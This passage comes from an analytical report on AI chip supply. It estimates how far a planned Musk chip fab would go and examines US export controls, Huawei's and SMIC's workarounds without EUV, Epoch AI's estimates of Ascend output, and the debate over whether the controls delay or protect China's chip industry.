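These figures assume that the plant runs at full capacity and that a fab's cost is proportional to its size. Using Bernstein's lower estimate of wafers per gigawatt would roughly double the figures, while spending on power plants would reduce them. In every case, the whole $119 billion site would supply at most about 3 per cent of a terawatt.

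Fifteen gigawatts a year would still be valuable, since Musk's companies aim to have 13 gigawatts of AI computing by the end of 2027, mostly on hardware they buy. The first phase alone would contribute much less, and SpaceX would have to keep buying most of its accelerators, as it told investors it would.

Cars and robots need little chipmaking capacity. Tesla designed its Optimus robot line in Fremont to eventually build one million robots a year. If each robot used two 400 mm² chips, the line would need two million chips a year, or about 1,700 wafer starts per month at 96 working dies per wafer. At an early defect density of 0.4 per square centimetre, it would need about 5,800 wafer starts per month. Even the Austin test line might supply much of this capacity if Tesla used it for steady production, though that would leave less time for experiments. Tesla's car chips also use conventional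 memory and simpler packages, so a shortage of HBM or CoWoS would not stop their production.

A modest Terafab could thus secure Tesla's chips long before it supplied a meaningful share of xAI's. But Tesla can also get chips from Samsung, whose first Taylor fab, in the same state, should eventually process around 50,000 wafers a month using Samsung's own process and staff. For cars and robots, Terafab would mainly be a second source in case Samsung's yields stay low or its other customers take the capacity. Only the orbital data centres need a plant near the size Musk announced.

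## What China built when purchases were barred

If Terafab fails, SpaceX and Tesla can keep buying chips from other companies. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, lost much of that choice after 2019, when the United States and its allies began to restrict what it could buy. Other Chinese companies later faced similar limits. Huawei has had to replace almost every foreign supplier, with the Chinese government's support.

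### The controls and where they stand

The United States restricts sales mainly through the Entity List, which names companies that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods. Leading-edge fabs all use American machines, so the foreign direct product rule could extend these limits to TSMC and stop it from making Huawei's chips.

| Year | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The US puts Huawei on the Entity List. The Netherlands does not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to China. |
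| 2020 | The US applies the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips and puts SMIC, China's largest foundry, on the Entity List. |
| 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips, and the machines to make them, to all of China. |
| 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands for ASML's better immersion scanners. |
| 2024 | The Netherlands adds two older immersion models. The US restricts HBM and more machines, and lists another 140 Chinese entities. |
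| 2025 | The US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, then approves sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. |

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the American measures and their gaps. The Entity List names specific companies, so an unlisted company can often buy what a listed one cannot. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was still unlisted in September 2025 and could buy American machines.

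Since then, the United States has loosened its controls on finished chips. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for such chips. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders, and may ship China no more than half as many units as it has shipped to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

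The administration has also moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. On 16 November 2026 it issued rules requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Congress may go further. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to adopt American controls on chipmaking machines. 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the act could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting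 ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the restrictions on machines might be delayed until 2027.

A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in April would also require a licence to service machines already installed in important Chinese fabs. That could hurt those fabs sooner than a ban on new machines, since scanners drift out of alignment without maintenance and SMIC's methods leave little room for error.

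### Huawei's replacement supply chain

TSMC made Huawei's early Ascend accelerators until it had to stop in 2020, and Huawei then turned to SMIC. By 2023 SMIC was making a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei, which surprised many American officials.

Huawei has also been linked to a wider group of companies. In 2025 the Financial Times used satellite images to identify three new fabs in Shenzhen. It reported that Huawei ran one, and that the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure ran the others. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also says that Huawei is building its own fabs, some of which are not under export controls, and developing processes with SMIC. The arrangement resembles vertical integration, but outsiders cannot be sure who owns or controls each part of it.

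China's AI chip output in 2025 is poor evidence of what it can make alone, because it relied heavily on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, in breach of the controls. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months before the American ban took effect. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* cites an estimate that TSMC made the vast majority of the 910C's dies.

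### Making advanced chips without EUV

SMIC prints its finest patterns with immersion scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The narrowest line that a scanner can print in a dense pattern is approximately

*R* = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* depends on the process and in practice cannot go much below 0.28. With an *NA* of 1.35, the result is 40 nanometres. The gap beside each line has to be as wide as the line, so the pattern can repeat only every 80 nanometres. A 7-nanometre process needs wires that repeat about every 40 nanometres, and a 5-nanometre process about every 28. (The names of processes stopped matching any real dimension long ago.) An EUV scanner, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, can print either pattern in one exposure.

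SMIC has to build such a layer up in several passes, which engineers call multipatterning. In the simplest version:

1. The fab prints every second line, 80 nanometres apart, and etches these lines into a temporary layer.
2. It coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps.
3. It etches the combined pattern into the chip.

The second exposure must place its lines almost exactly halfway between those of the first. If they are 3 nanometres off, gaps that should all measure 20 nanometres alternate between 23 and 17, and some wires may touch or carry signals too slowly.

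Another version avoids this error. The fab prints lines 80 nanometres apart, covers them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' two sides. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, so the pattern repeats every 40 nanometres. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 20 nanometres. The walls are continuous, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires.

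ASML once estimated that the critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip need 34 lithography steps with immersion scanners, compared with nine with EUV. A common rule of thumb allows 1 to 1.5 days for each step, including deposition, etching and inspection. The 25 extra steps would therefore keep a wafer in the fab four to five weeks longer. If each extra step left 99 per cent of the dies working, only 78 per cent would survive all 25. The same machines would also process fewer wafers, about 30 per cent fewer if each wafer needed 85 steps in total instead of 60.

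By Epoch's figures, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 per cent more.

**Yield.** There is little public evidence on SMIC's yield. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that the yield of Ascend chips had risen from about 20 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year. If that figure is for the 910C's 665 mm² dies, the simple yield model gives a defect density of 0.14 per square centimetre, not far from TSMC's. Epoch AI uses the illustration of a 70 per cent yield on a 137 mm² phone chip. That implies a density of 0.26, at which only 18 per cent of the 665 mm² dies would have no defects. The Financial Times figure may include partly defective dies that Huawei can still sell, or dies that TSMC made.

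Huawei has reduced its losses from defects by using smaller dies. Its current accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. At the higher defect density, a wafer would give about 14 good dies of the old size or 50 of the new one, so the smaller dies would provide more than twice as much working silicon.

**Chinese lithography.** A Chinese EUV scanner would remove most of these extra steps. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects no usable machine until after 2030. SMIC has also tested a Chinese immersion scanner, according to the Financial Times. That scanner would protect SMIC against a ban on ASML's machines but would not by itself make its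 transistors smaller.

Huawei is trying to increase transistor density by stacking one logic die on top of another. It reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors in the same footprint. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. Stacking suits China because most of the bonding machines it requires are still free of export controls. But one defective die ruins the pair, and at the yields in Epoch's example, only about 1 per cent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work.

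### How many accelerators Huawei can make

In September 2026, Epoch AI published its estimate of Huawei's output. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives a shorter account. Memory is the scarcest part, so Epoch estimated how many accelerators each source of memory could supply.

| Source of memory | Accelerator | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese LPDDR, a slower memory | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
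| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million is nearly double the 800,000 of 2025 and is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch took unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, assumed they came from restricted memory, and divided them by $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative.

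Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak calculating speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 950DT counts as about half an H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than 4 per cent of the 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6 per cent. The measure leaves out memory speed, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia, and software, where it is further behind.

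SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about logic. It puts SMIC's capacity for 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. The two estimates are compatible because SMIC could make far more dies than Huawei has memory for. At the pessimistic yields above, Epoch's 1.5 million accelerators would need roughly 100,000 wafers a year, or about 14 per cent of SMIC's 2026 capacity.

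The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is harder to reconcile with Epoch's estimate. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch's figure for 2026 would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia makes this year. The Council presumably started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's production. Epoch's estimate seems the better guide because it is more detailed and more recent.

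The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on CXMT and smugglers. CXMT is expected to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Epoch estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's expected output that year. In an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many HBM wafers as China starts at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

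### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides independent evidence of how much computing capacity these chips supply. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the site's capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could draw. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested which buildings were running. They assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling about four months before each building opened.

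The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

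Horinger also shows that weaker chips need more electricity for the same performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the working servers at 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A megawatt can run about 600 accelerators in Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each worth about 2.5 H100s, for a total of 1,500 H100-equivalents. Huawei therefore needs around three times as much power for the same peak performance. China has plenty of electricity, so it can supply the extra power.

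### How much Chinese AI work runs on Chinese chips

Running finished models has moved to Chinese chips faster than training them has. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 the AI developer DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for users on Huawei hardware. DeepSeek says that Ascend 950 chips already handle large amounts of live traffic. According to company figures for the 950DT in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), half of all answers begin within 277 milliseconds, and the text then arrives at about 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second.

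Those are good speeds for any chip, but the traffic was favourable. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, and DeepSeek had stored the results for 97 per cent of them from earlier requests, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. The figures show that Ascend can support a commercial service, but not how it would compare with Nvidia's hardware on the same requests.

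Training is harder, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks and Huawei's software is less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan has since said it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China examines whether that claim is plausible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to train on Western chips when they can get them for at least the next few years.

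No reliable count exists of the share of Chinese companies' AI work that runs on domestic chips, but it can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's production of AI compute, so all Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies also rent about a million in foreign data centres, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China also has older domestic chips and an unknown number of Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled. Plausibly, about half of all AI work runs on domestic chips, and a smaller share of training does. The November rules on remote access could raise the domestic share by making foreign capacity harder to rent.

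### Delay or protection

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls work and should stay. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute in a single year than it could make until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's numbers support this, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and three million of them would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch also attributes much of Huawei's lag to the controls, because they limit the density of its chips and the memory available for them.

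CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds instead that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals and have clearly sped up China's drive for self-reliance. A Chinese developer that could buy any Nvidia chip would have had little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek now does that work and gives the code away, which makes Huawei's next chip easier to sell. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) counts a protected home market among China's main structural advantages, because steady demand pays for research and larger plants.

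American policy is only partly responsible for that protection. In 2014, long before the controls, China set a goal of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and its government has also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Without the controls, China would probably still have built up SMIC and CXMT, but with better machines and fewer guaranteed customers.

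The two readings are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because they mostly concern different controls. A ban on finished accelerators sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on EUV scanners and HBM limits how many of them it can serve. Selling H200s while withholding machines would expose Huawei to more competition and keep the limit on its production, but it would also give Chinese developers the compute that the policy was meant to deny them. Which effect matters more depends on the period. The delay is large and measurable until about 2030. After that, much depends on whether China's own scanners work, and the evidence on that is still poor.

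### What carries over to an American developer

China's experience confirms that money cannot shorten the work much. Seven years after the first measures, Huawei's best chip has half the calculating speed of one that Nvidia shipped in 2022. Chinese state funding has exceeded $150 billion, nearly four times the CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants, according to Legis1, which cites a Congressional Research Service report on older types of chip. China also already had an established chipmaker, SMIC, which was founded in 2000 and had working fabs, experienced staff and a large stock of foreign machines before the controls began.

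Huawei's bottleneck also shifted, much as it has for everyone else. Once SMIC could make enough dies, Huawei ran short of HBM, and its engineers had to split one product into two so that one of them could work without it. An American developer that built only a logic fab could also run short of HBM.

The memory stockpile may be the most useful precedent. Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks before the ban, which would have cost about $3 billion at $15 per gigabyte, a tenth of the price of a fab module. The stacks were enough for one to two million accelerators and supplied Huawei for nearly two years. Stockpiling worked because Samsung still had memory to sell in 2024. Most memory output is now under contract, so this would be harder to repeat today.

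Much of Huawei's lost performance, however, is a poor guide to American prospects, because it comes largely from the lack of EUV. A developer in Texas or Arizona can order EUV scanners, license a current process and hire the machine makers' engineers, so its first chips could be far closer to the leading edge than SMIC's.

The American developer would be worse off in one respect, because its early chips would have to compete with better ones. Huawei's customers accept chips that use three times the power because they can't freely buy better ones, and neither can their Chinese competitors. SMIC can therefore learn by making products that would fail in an open market. The American developer's competitors would be using Nvidia's newest hardware from the first day, and its own engineers would ask for the same.
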